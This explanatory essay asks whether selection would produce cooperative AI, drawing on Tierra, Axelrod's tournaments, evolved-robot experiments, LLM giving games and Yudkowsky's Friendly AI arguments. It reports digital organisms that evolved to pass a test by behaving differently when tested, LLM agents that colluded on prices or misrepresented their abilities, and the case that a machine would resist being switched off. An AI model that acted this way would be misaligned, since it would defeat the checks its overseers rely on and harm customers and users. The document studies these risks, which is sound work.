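By 1995 Ray had moved to ATR, the Kyoto laboratory where de Garis was working on his artificial brain. Tierra had stopped producing more complex programs. Ray wrote in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995) that there was "just no need to do anything more complicated than copy yourself quickly". A larger program took longer to copy, so it lost to a simple one of twenty to sixty bytes.

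Ray proposed to give the programs a larger and more varied world. Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on thousands of connected computers, and programs could move from one to another. The programs would get only the processor time the owners weren't using, so the supply would keep changing. Ray expected selection to favour programs that could sense where processor time was plentiful, and he imagined some circling the planet every day to stay on the dark side, where the owners were asleep. The programs would also have to avoid all moving to the best machine at once. Some might consist of "cells" on many different machines, with each cell sending information to a kind of central nervous system. Ray hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period when complex animals appeared rather suddenly on Earth.

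All these abilities would help a program find resources and reproduce. Ray didn't predict that the programs would be considerate towards people. He called them "wild" and expected people to make them useful afterwards.

He had a good argument for this order. Breeders can turn poor corn into better corn, but someone who had seen only algae could never have thought of corn, let alone bred algae into it. Natural selection would therefore produce the new kinds of software, and "digital naturalists" would search them for anything useful. They would take promising programs to farms and breed them, perhaps adding handwritten code, to strengthen the useful behaviour and reduce the "unruly wild behavior". Before selling a program, a company would disable its ability to reproduce and mutate.

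Buyers wouldn't have to understand the code. Ray compared them to the owner of a puppy, who can't inspect its nerve cells but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. He thought judging programs by their behaviour was good enough for fuzzy tasks such as recognising patterns, though not for accounting.

Ray's main safety concern was keeping the wild programs contained. In 1991 he had warned that programs evolving in the language of real computers might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierran programs ran only on the virtual computer and were just data to a real one, and the software that would carry them across the network didn't evolve. Ray compared this software to a mail program. He argued that emails pass through the network as harmless data, even though the people who write them are beyond anyone's control and sometimes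 malicious. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

The containment argument is sound for the wild programs, as long as the virtual computer has no flaws. It is weaker for the tame ones, because Ray suggested making them faster by translating them into code that could run directly on customers' machines, which would remove the main barrier. The comparison with email also leaves out harm to people, since a message that does no harm to the mail program can still do a lot of harm to someone who believes it.

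### What came of the reserve

Ray (1996), in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, still hoped to get thousands of people to take part. Early tests on a few machines went badly. In June 1996 more than 90 per cent of the programs that moved between computers got lost, and the population quickly evolved to reproduce only on their home machines. In tests up to January 1997, programs that compared machines before choosing one lost out to simpler programs that chose at random. Ray suspected that each program could compare too few machines in its lifetime, so he rewrote the ancestor to compare eight at once.

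The rewritten ancestor had two types of cell, one for copying and one for sensing. In his 2000 article *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray reports that the sensing cells had since evolved into two types with different tasks, making three types in all. He saw this as the first sign of the growth in complexity he was looking for. He also wrote that the original Tierra always ended in permanent stasis, and that nobody yet knew whether digital evolution would ever come near what evolution had achieved in living things. The article mentions no domesticated programs. According to Grow by Ginkgo, the network version faltered because the programs reproduced so fast that the bandwidth became ruinously expensive.

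Tierra therefore gives good evidence about the wild half of Ray's plan, on a small scale, and none about the taming.

### Programs that stopped copying during the test

Taming wild programs involves testing them and removing the unsuitable ones. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who had helped write the report of a Tierra workshop in 1995, found that even a simple version of this can go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes what happened.

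Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. In his system, programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. He wanted to keep such improvements out of the experiment, so whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

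Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as Ofria had intended, but then started to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked dead in the test and then copied faster than their parents in the main population.

The filter deleted mutants that were fast in the test and kept any that, by accident of their code, were fast only elsewhere. These survivors multiplied. No program had to understand that it was in a test for this to happen. Ofria had meant the filter to stand outside the evolving population, but in practice it was part of the environment to which the population adapted.

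He next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main population, so that programs could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise. Some programs now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population.

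The buyer in the robot-fleet example wiped out a design by refusing a fifth of its copies in every generation. Ofria's system removed half of the fast mutants, but it was a weaker filter because it tested a program only when a mutation occurred. Suppose a mutant line loses half its members in the test and afterwards leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that its rivals leave. As long as its descendants are exact copies, they don't face the test again, and the line makes up the loss within eight generations.

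Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This is one researcher's story, chosen from 90 submissions for a collection about surprises, so it can't show how often such evasion happens, but it does show that a persistent experimenter can prevent it. Ofria's task was easier than breeding Ray's wild programs for good conduct towards people would be, because a computer can measure copying speed continuously. A breeder would first have to find a measure of good conduct, and would then have to keep measuring it after the programs had left the farm.

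## The case that selection favours cooperators: repeated games and evolved robots

Tierra's social programs helped only neighbours that carried nearly the same code. Game theory offers a broader argument, in which the two parties can be strangers. If they are likely to meet again, and each can tell how the other behaved last time, a party that helps will keep receiving help and one that cheats will lose it. Selection can then favour helpers even if nobody breeds them for it. Moravec's argument about the reputations of Exes is a version of this. In its strongest form, the argument is that machines should cooperate better than people do, because they can live longer, remember more partners and perhaps show each other their code.

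The argument works when both sides need each other. Whether it applies to humans depends on how much machines would lose if humans stopped helping them.

### The mine and the town

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a machine runs a mine and a nearby town makes its spare parts. In each round the machine can send the ore it promised or keep it, and the town can send the parts or keep them. Game theorists call sending "cooperating" and keeping "defecting". The machine's payoffs might be:

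| | Town sends the parts | Town keeps the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine sends the ore | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Machine keeps the ore | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The town faces the same payoffs. If they play only once, the machine does better by keeping the ore whatever the town does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the town cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The town can reason the same way, so each ends up with 1 when they could each have had 3.

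Repeating the game changes this. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows the current one. If *w* is 0.9, the two sides will play ten rounds on average, and if the machine keeps the ore today, it may get no parts in any later round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to send him programs for playing the repeated game. He received fourteen, added one that moved at random, and had every program play every other for 200 rounds. The winner was the shortest program, "tit for tat", submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, although many of the entrants had studied the first tournament and were trying to beat it.

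Tit for tat never defects first, so it can't outscore its partner in a match. It won on total points because it did fairly well against almost every opponent, while exploitative programs did badly against each other. In the second tournament, all but one of the top fifteen programs were "nice", meaning they never defected first.

Axelrod then simulated selection by giving programs with higher scores a larger share of the next generation. Some exploiters spread at first by scoring well against programs that were easy to exploit. As those programs died out, the exploiters lost their main source of points and declined too, and tit for tat became the most common program. Axelrod had fixed the payoffs but gave no points for niceness itself, which spread because it earned higher payoffs.

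A population in which everybody defects is also stable, so cooperation has to get started somehow. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod showed that a small cluster is enough. Take the payoffs above with *w* at 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 a round for ten rounds, or 30. Two constant defectors earn 10. A tit-for-tat player that meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, about 9 in all. If a fraction *p* of the newcomers' matches are with each other, they beat the defectors when

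30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means when *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Once the cooperators have taken over, no such small cluster of defectors can push them out, since defectors do badly with each other as well.

This result is strong because it doesn't depend on kinship, foresight or goodwill, and it explains how decent conduct could spread in a population that began with none. Cooperators help any partner that can return the help, and the argument does not exclude humans.

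### If the machine can make its own parts

How high *w* has to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the town retaliates for good: it sends parts until the machine keeps the ore once, and never sends any again. If the machine always cooperates, it can expect

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R / (1 − *w*).

If it defects at once, it gets T in the first round and P in every later one:

T + *w*P + *w*²P + … = T + *w*P / (1 − *w*).

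Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the machine gets better at making its own parts, only P rises, because P is what the machine earns when neither side helps the other.

| P, the machine's payoff without human help | Lowest *w* at which cooperating pays | Average number of rounds this implies |
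|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | Never certain to end |

At P = 3, no *w* below 1 is enough, because the town can only threaten to cut the machine's earnings from R to P, and the two are now equal. Even if the machine expected to deal with the town for a thousand years, it would still earn more by keeping the ore on the first day.

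These payoffs are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the formula shows that the argument from repetition depends on the gap between R and P, though people often say it needs rough equality of power. A weak partner can keep that gap wide by supplying something the strong one can't get elsewhere. A town with the only deposit of some rare metal, for example, could give a much cleverer machine a reason to cooperate. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, worried that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence on which the human social contract rests. Rough equality matters because a machine that can do everything people do, and more cheaply, is unlikely to need anything from them.

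People could also lower P by punishing a cheat as well as refusing to trade. If the town can cut the mine's electricity and leave the machine with −5 a round, the threshold falls to 2/10, or 0.2. This works as long as the town can still cut the power. Moravec's police clauses served roughly the same purpose.

### Danielson's players

Axelrod's programs responded to each other's past moves. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson asked what would happen if the players met only once, with no past moves to respond to and no chance to retaliate. Programs still have an advantage over people in this case, because one program can read another's code.

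Danielson was building on the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued in *Morals by Agreement* that it is rational to become the kind of person who cooperates with others of that kind, provided that people can tell each other's kind well enough. Danielson tested this by writing the kinds as short programs and letting each inspect its opponent before moving. Four of them matter most here:

- The unconditional cooperator helps everyone.
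- The unconditional defector helps no one.
- The conditional cooperator helps anyone who will help it.
- The reciprocal cooperator helps only those whose help depends on its own.

The last two behave differently towards the unconditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator helps it in return. A reciprocal cooperator works out that the help will come anyway, and takes it for nothing. With the payoffs used above, and each program also playing a copy of itself, the scores are:

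| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Danielson concluded that the reciprocal cooperator was the most successful of these, and that Gauthier's more generous character was missing gains it could have made. Both conditional players beat the defector, so the result supports the claim that cooperation can be advantageous even between strangers who never meet again. But the most generous player of all comes last, and the winner's extra points all come from exploiting it.

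A conditional cooperator has to judge the other player correctly. If it mistakes a defector for a friend, it gets 0, and if it mistakes a friend for a defector, it gives up 2 points. Judging correctly is difficult because if A decides by running B's program, and B decides by running A's, neither will ever finish. One of Danielson's players avoids this loop by comparing the other program's text with its own and cooperating only with exact copies of itself. This is safe, but it rules out cooperating with a friendly program written in a different style.

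Humans would be at a disadvantage in such a world. They have no source code to show, so a machine that cooperates only on proof would have to refuse them or accept weaker evidence. If the machines had evolved to be as opaque as de Garis's line detector, humans would also struggle to understand them. People who help machines whatever the machines do, for example by keeping power stations running because they need the electricity themselves, are in the position of the unconditional cooperator.

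### Hall's two claims

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall was more hopeful. He made two claims that are easy to confuse because machines end up virtuous in both.

Hall's earlier claim, in *Ethics for Machines* (2000), is that moral codes evolve. He compares morality to language. People are born ready to learn a moral code, much as they are born ready to learn a grammar, and the codes vary between cultures within limits. A code contains rules that go against people's own interests and common sense, but such rules can survive because societies that follow good ones grow, win wars and attract imitators. The rules may start out more or less at random, and no one has to understand why they work. Hall thinks the codes are often "smarter than the people are" because they reflect long-term effects that nobody could have predicted.

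If this is right, it should apply to machines. Hall expected robots with consciences to appear and thrive eventually, because there is a niche for nearly independent beings that can coordinate through a shared moral sense. But he advised against waiting for evolution to produce them, because it would go through many societies of AIs, most of which would die out when their poor early ethics led them to fight each other. He wanted people to study their own moral sense closely enough to build something like it into machines from the start.

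Hall also warned against programming machines to treat humans as a special case, because beings cleverer than us would find the loopholes or remove the instructions. He thought they would need an ethics that was as valuable to them as to us. This criterion is sensible but hard to satisfy. A society of machines would benefit from a rule against cheating each other, but a rule to support humans would be a burden, as with Moravec's Exes, so by Hall's own theory a society that dropped it might do better.

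Hall's account of which codes have worked in the past makes this more worrying. He observes that societies tend to extend the protection of their rules to more people, because trade and security improve when groups merge, but he adds that this happens when competition for resources isn't too severe. He also says slavery was historically common under codes that gave people unequal standing. A code can therefore help a society prosper for centuries while treating some of the people who live under it as property. We can't tell from the theory what standing a society of machines would give to humans.

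Hall made the other claim in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his later book *Beyond AI*. He argues that people have become morally better mostly because they have become smarter, and that cleverer machines should be better still. In his view, cheating helps the cheater only in the short term, and smarter people are more likely to see this. As evidence he cites the lower average IQ of criminals and a World Bank survey that put wealth per head at about $439,000 in rich countries and $7,500 in poor ones. About 80 per cent of the wealth in the rich countries was intangible, such as education and the rule of law.

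The crime figures are weak support because they leave out uncaught offenders, and clever offenders may be better at avoiding capture. The wealth figures are more persuasive, but they show how much people gain from living among trustworthy equals. An intelligent machine would presumably understand the formula for *w* as well as Axelrod did. It would cooperate reliably when *w* was above the threshold, but it would also notice sooner than a stupid machine when *w* had fallen below it. Intelligence helps a being see what is in its interests, so it makes the being kinder only if kindness serves those interests or the being already cared about others.

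Hall himself lists as "bad news" that AIs could differ in ability far more than humans do, which could cancel the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity. He also expects corporate AIs to start out selfish. His main reassurance for humans is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

In his example, you can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Joe spends his eight-hour day making eight doohickeys and swaps them for twelve of your widgets. You save half an hour and he saves four. The arithmetic is correct, but your saving shrinks as you get faster. If a machine works a thousand times as fast as you do, the same swap saves it 1.8 seconds a day. In the repeated game, R is then 1.8 seconds better than P. The principle shows that trading with Joe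 beats leaving him alone, but not that it beats taking his workbench, and Moravec's fast Exes had to choose whether to trade with their slow neighbours or take from them.

Hall also asked which traits would last while a machine repeatedly redesigned itself. His candidates include knowledge of economics, the ability to give others a reliable guarantee, and self-interest. He considers self-interest useful because a community can reward or punish a being that has it. This is a reasonable basis for cooperation with a community strong enough to reward and punish. The bedridden man, who can do neither, would have to rely on the conscience that Hall wanted people to build in by hand.

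### Hamilton's rule in a box of robots

Selection can also produce help that nobody repays. The biologist William Hamilton explained how in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses in copies, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the same gene. An identical copy has an *r* of 1, and a stranger has an *r* of 0.

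The rule is hard to test in animals because it is hard to measure how much helping others reduces an animal's number of offspring. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) instead simulated small wheeled robots, for which they could set *b* and *c* themselves. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. Each robot had a simple neural network whose 33 connections were its genes, which started out random. A robot earned points by pushing food items to a white wall, and one output of its network determined whether it kept the points for an item or gave them to the other seven robots in its group. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes.

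The researchers tried five levels of relatedness (*r*), which they set by varying the number of clones in a group, and five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). They ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each time. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither more sharing nor less, and sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others.

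The results for unrelated groups are the most relevant to humans. In the condition most favourable to sharing, an item was worth a hundred times as much to the group if a robot gave it away as to the robot if it kept it. Robots with even a quarter of full relatedness shared nearly everything, while unrelated robots shared almost nothing. When *r* is zero, *rb* is zero however large the benefit, so Hamilton's rule never favours giving something up to help a non-relative.

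Humans carry none of a machine's code, so selection by this route would favour machines that make sacrifices for their own copies. Software is easy to copy, and a firm that runs ten thousand copies of one agent against a rival's ten thousand has in effect set up two groups of clones. Markets can also produce families of related agents by themselves. In the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each token, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder in eight out of ten runs. Those agents could not help each other, so the experiment shows only how quickly selection can fill a market with relatives.

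### Blue lights

An earlier experiment from the same Swiss laboratories varied both how closely the robots were related and what the program selected. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted around the food at once, so attracting others increased competition and led to some pushing.

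Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. The program either copied the best 20 per cent of individual robots or took robots at random from the best 20 per cent of colonies. The researchers repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose lights they had disabled.

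| | Program copies the best individuals | Program copies robots from the best colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies of clones | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights |
| Colonies of unrelated robots | Misleading signals; colonies do worse than without lights | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights |

Useful signals came in two types. Among clones selected by colony, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197. But none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have caused confusion.

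Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet other robots were still drawn to the light in 17 of the 20 runs. The researchers think this attraction evolved because early robots flashed at random and successful ones gathered at the food. There was therefore more blue light near the food, and approaching it helped robots find the food. Once most robots did this, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by shining its light somewhere else.

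A follow-up paper, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), traced this process generation by generation in unrelated robots. The information in the blue light peaked around generation 16 and then fell sharply as robots evolved to stay dark near the food, which, as in Tierra, required no intent. By the end, about 61 per cent never lit up near the food. As the lights became less informative, other robots responded to them less, so the robots that still lit up there lost little by giving away some information.

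Useful signals evolved even among unrelated robots because the program scored whole colonies, which is good news for breeders. A company that breeds assistants could likewise score whole hospital wards, including the patients, and copy the assistants from the wards that do best. The robots' score counted the time every colony member spent at the food, so a robot that misled the others lowered its own colony's score. A ward's score would need to count patients in the same way, because suffering that didn't affect the score would have no effect on which assistants were copied.

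Unrelated individuals can also cooperate when their interests coincide, as long as neither has an easier way to earn the same reward. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots in groups of ten that pushed tokens to a wall. A large token needed at least two robots and gave every member of the group a point. With only large tokens in the arena, robots learned to push together in all 20 runs. The researchers then added small tokens, which one robot could push alone to earn a point for itself. Clones kept pushing the large tokens, but unrelated robots switched to the small ones, which gave them the same personal reward with less effort, even though each large token was worth ten points to the group.

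### Why tit for tat needed an author

Axelrod's simulated selection started with strategies that people had written. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) found that selection mostly can't create a reciprocator from scratch.

Their simulated robots foraged in pairs. Sometimes a robot got stuck, and it broke free five times faster if its partner waited beside it, though the partner lost foraging time by doing so. Clones evolved to help each other. Unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by accident, because they steered around a stuck partner to avoid collisions. The researchers then gave the robots a memory neuron that recorded how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations in each of ten populations, the robots still ignored this record.

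André and Nolfi showed that reciprocity was possible in this world and would have been advantageous. Over 1,500 generations, they bred an efficient reciprocator by rewarding robots for helping when the memory neuron was high and penalising them for helping when it was low. When they added about one such robot per generation to freely evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and helping reached fairly high levels.

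Reciprocity was hard to evolve because the closest reciprocator they could breed differed from a selfish robot by 15 mutations, and the half-finished versions did badly. Some became so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others collided and got stuck. They also had no other reciprocators to benefit from, so selection didn't favour improvements. Starting with robots that always helped didn't work either, because selection removed the helping before it became conditional in any robot.

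This result comes from one simulated task, and the researchers point out that reciprocity has evolved in some species. Still, it fits Hall's advice to build in a conscience rather than wait for one to evolve. A breeder can produce conditional helpers, and natural selection can then maintain them if the payoffs are right.

### Language models that give

Language models don't face that obstacle, because a model can write "help those who have helped others" in a single sentence. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested what happens to such sentences over generations. Their method has become a starting point for work on evolving populations of language models:

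1. Twelve agents that run the same model each write a strategy for a giving game. Each has 10 units.
2. In each of twelve rounds the agents meet in new pairs. One of each pair may give up some units, and the other receives double the amount.
3. The giver first sees how its partner has behaved in earlier rounds. No two agents meet twice, so a gift can't be repaid by the person who received it, only by others who hear about it.
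4. The six richest agents survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.
5. The whole process runs for ten generations.

Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and a simple version has a rule that closely resembles Hamilton's. If people help anyone with a good enough record, cheats can't get ahead as long as *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other's record. When gifts double in value, *q* has to be above one half. As Danielson would have recognised, agents that help everyone, cheats included, are a weakness. While there are no cheats about, they do just as well as agents that check records, so they can become common, and cheats can then live off them.

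The outcome depended heavily on the model. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up much richer. Their strategies grew more elaborate, and some took into account how a partner's earlier partners had treated others. They did even better when they could spend resources to punish another agent. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made little progress, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the agents happened to start with.

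All three models date from 2024 and have had several successors, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's systems. The lasting point is that the same selection rule increased giving in one population and reduced it in another. Selection acted on the strategies each model tended to write, which came from its training. Vallinder and Hughes also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for it. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, the experiment had no control without selection. Some of the change may therefore have come from how a model rewrites strategies, regardless of their success.

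In this game, agents help other agents with good records. Each agent takes turns giving and receiving, so each can earn a record. Someone who could only receive would never earn one, so a strategy that rewards past generosity would not help them. Humans are involved only indirectly, as the people such agents might represent. Vallinder and Hughes describe, for example, self-driving cars whose agents coordinate their routes, which would reduce congestion and pollution for everyone. They also note that agents might cooperate against humans.

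Work from 2026 has begun to show what that could look like, although it studied markets rather than giving games, and agents that revise their own instructions rather than selection among many agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Tian in which a language model gave strategic advice to two competing sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. In another experiment, by Ying and colleagues, agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more work. Tian's sellers were cooperating in the sense that Axelrod's tournaments reward, since each did better because the other held back, but in a real market their customers would pay more as a result.

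## Yudkowsky's objection in 2001: selection keeps only what it tests

A machine has game-theoretic reasons to help those who can help it back. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wanted goodwill that would outlast those reasons, and he doubted that selection would produce it. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, both when it can barely make plans in the real world and when it is far more intelligent than people.

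Yudkowsky argued that human selfishness came from natural selection, so a designed mind needn't have it. He also argued that breeding an AI would keep only the traits the breeder tests for, so kindness would probably disappear unless it was one of them. He still thought breeding might work with enough precautions, but he preferred to let a well-designed AI improve itself.

### Where selfishness comes from

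Yudkowsky distinguishes supergoals, which a mind pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues as means to other goals. People want roughly the same things, but each person's supergoals centre on themselves. He attributes this to selection, which acted on our ancestors mainly through the survival and reproduction of individuals. Kindness to children, relatives and trading partners also evolved, but because it helped the individual's genes.

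A designed mind has no such centre unless somebody adds one. Yudkowsky imagines someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. Such an AI could care a great deal about the people nearby without counting itself among those whose welfare matters. It would have no selfish urges to suppress. Yudkowsky thought this was essential because he didn't believe anyone could control a selfish mind once it could rewrite itself.

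His longest example is about revenge. If somebody punches a human in the nose, the human's fists clench at once. That reaction depends on complicated machinery that evolved over a very long time, and it won't appear in a program by itself. An AI that was punched might still reason that hitting back deters attackers, or that hitting a human would turn the onlookers against it. It would retaliate only when doing so served its other goals.

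Yudkowsky had often heard the reply that an AI would eventually give itself an instinct because an instinct is faster. He estimated that this would make the AI's response between 0.01 and 1 per cent quicker. But the AI would also sometimes hit people when doing so went against its own goals, so by those goals the instinct would do more harm than good.

This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent machine must want what people want, but it doesn't show that an unselfish machine is safe. A machine whose only goal is to reduce traffic would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reduce traffic when it is off. Yudkowsky accepted that self-protection could be a useful subgoal, which is why he wanted friendliness to rank above it.

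The argument also depends on the machine starting more or less from scratch. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about ambition, revenge and the fear of death, so it can pick up human patterns of behaviour without going through human evolution. Yudkowsky saw a version of this and wrote in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the "punch back" answer from its memories of human literature. He treated it as a minor complication, but it matters much more for machines that learn most of what they know from human writing.

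### Friends for as long as it pays

Yudkowsky agreed that cooperation is useful to almost any mind that lives among near-equals, because they can hurt it or have things it wants. He pointed out that this holds for a Friendly AI, for an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and for one that ultimately wants to exterminate humanity. This cooperation would last only while the machines remained roughly our equals, a condition he connected with Axelrod's work on repeated games.

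Human friendship often lasts longer than that. People look after friends who have become a burden, and Yudkowsky thought selection itself had produced this loyalty. He gave two reasons. Our ancestors couldn't foresee who would be useful later, so those who dropped friends too readily lost some valuable ones. Our ancestors could also tell, imperfectly, whether a friend was sincere, and they preferred allies who would stand by them.

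This is an important concession to the hopeful side, because it means selection can produce something close to benevolence, though only under particular conditions. Suppose bringing water to the bedridden man takes a robot 2 units of effort, and he will return 10 units of help if he recovers. With a 30 per cent chance of recovery, the expected return is 3 units and the help is worth giving. At 10 per cent it is 1 unit, and a robot that calculates accurately will stop, while a human friend who never made the calculation would carry on. So as a machine gets better at forecasting, it benefits less from loyalty that ignores forecasts.

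An AI could still benefit from a reputation for loyalty, but only with parties worth having as partners, and humans might no longer be among them. Yudkowsky concluded that lasting loyalty would have to come from the programmers or from an evolutionary history like ours.

Some people had suggested that humans should treat early AIs well so that the AIs would return the favour. Yudkowsky didn't object to treating them well, but he saw no advantage in making friendliness depend on it. Writing "be friendly to humanity for ever, provided that people are kind to you while you are weak" into a machine is no easier than writing "be friendly to humanity". An AI that was returning a favour might also decide it had done enough, and "pension us off" with 1 per cent of the galaxy while keeping the rest.

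### His reply to "capitalist AI"

Another argument was that a society of selfish, competing AIs should outperform a society of Friendly AIs with shared goals, just as market economies have outperformed centrally planned ones. The competitive society would direct resources to its most efficient members, whereas the Friendly AIs would presumably divide everything equally.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AIs need not divide things equally. Suppose two AIs share 100 processors, and the first solves three problems per processor while the second solves one. An equal split gives 200 solutions. If more solutions would benefit humans, both AIs should want the first to have all 100 processors, which gives 300. They could reach this allocation by bidding against each other in an imitation market, or the second could just give its processors to the first.

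He thought that people who admire markets had mistaken a constraint for an advantage. Trade works well among humans because it gets mostly selfish beings to work together. Friendly AIs could trade wherever trade works, and could also use arrangements that leave one of them worse off. The second AI in the example could give up its last processor and stop running, which a selfish AI would refuse to do however much the others benefited.

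This answers the claim that efficiency requires selfishness, but it is less convincing about information. Miller and Drexler had favoured markets as a way to use scattered knowledge, and shared goals don't gather that knowledge in one place. An imitation market could gather it if every AI reported honestly, as AIs with the same goals would have good reason to. But an AI whose goals had gone wrong could easily exploit the others' trust by exaggerating how much it could do with more processors.

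Yudkowsky's fallback argument was that even if selfish AIs were more efficient, it would be better to accept a slower, unselfish one. Other instincts limit human selfishness, but an AI whose only supergoal was its own survival would have no such instincts, so it would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish". If leaving selfishness out proved to be a mistake, a Friendly AI could correct it later, whereas a selfish AI would be very hard to make friendly.

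### Breeding an AI on chess

Yudkowsky's opponents often said that only evolution could build an AI, so the AI would end up with human instincts. He answered that selection produces a given instinct only under the right conditions, which can be quite peculiar.

He illustrates this with four equally able people who want to become chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and honestly expects to do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve the tribe but overestimates himself, so he makes grand promises in good faith. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities. The self-deceiver wins because he promises the most and nobody can catch him lying. To breed the same bias into an AI, a programmer would have to deliberately create a society whose members compete and cooperate, can lie to one another, and have something like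 a face that partly reveals what they believe.

He then considers a much simpler breeding programme that makes many copies of an AI, mutates them at random, has them play chess and copies the winners. The AI will become good at protecting pawns, because its opponents attack them in every game, but it won't develop an instinct to protect its own memory or program, because no chess move threatens either.

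The AI won't acquire a drive to reproduce either. Suppose the first AI wants to win only because it wants to reproduce and the programme copies winners. A mutant that simply wants to win will choose the same moves with less thinking, so it will do slightly better. Over many rounds, the longer chain of reasoning will disappear. Yudkowsky expected any set of supergoals to collapse into "Win at chess" in this way.

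The same thing happens to kindness. An AI might start out wanting to win because winning contributes to research that helps people. A mutant that wants only to win plays just as well, so kindness can disappear even if selection doesn't favour cruelty. If random mutations break an untested trait in 1 per cent of lines each generation, and the broken lines are neither repaired nor removed, about 37 per cent of lines still have the trait after 100 generations and about 5 per cent after 300. The trait disappears faster if it also uses up thinking time.

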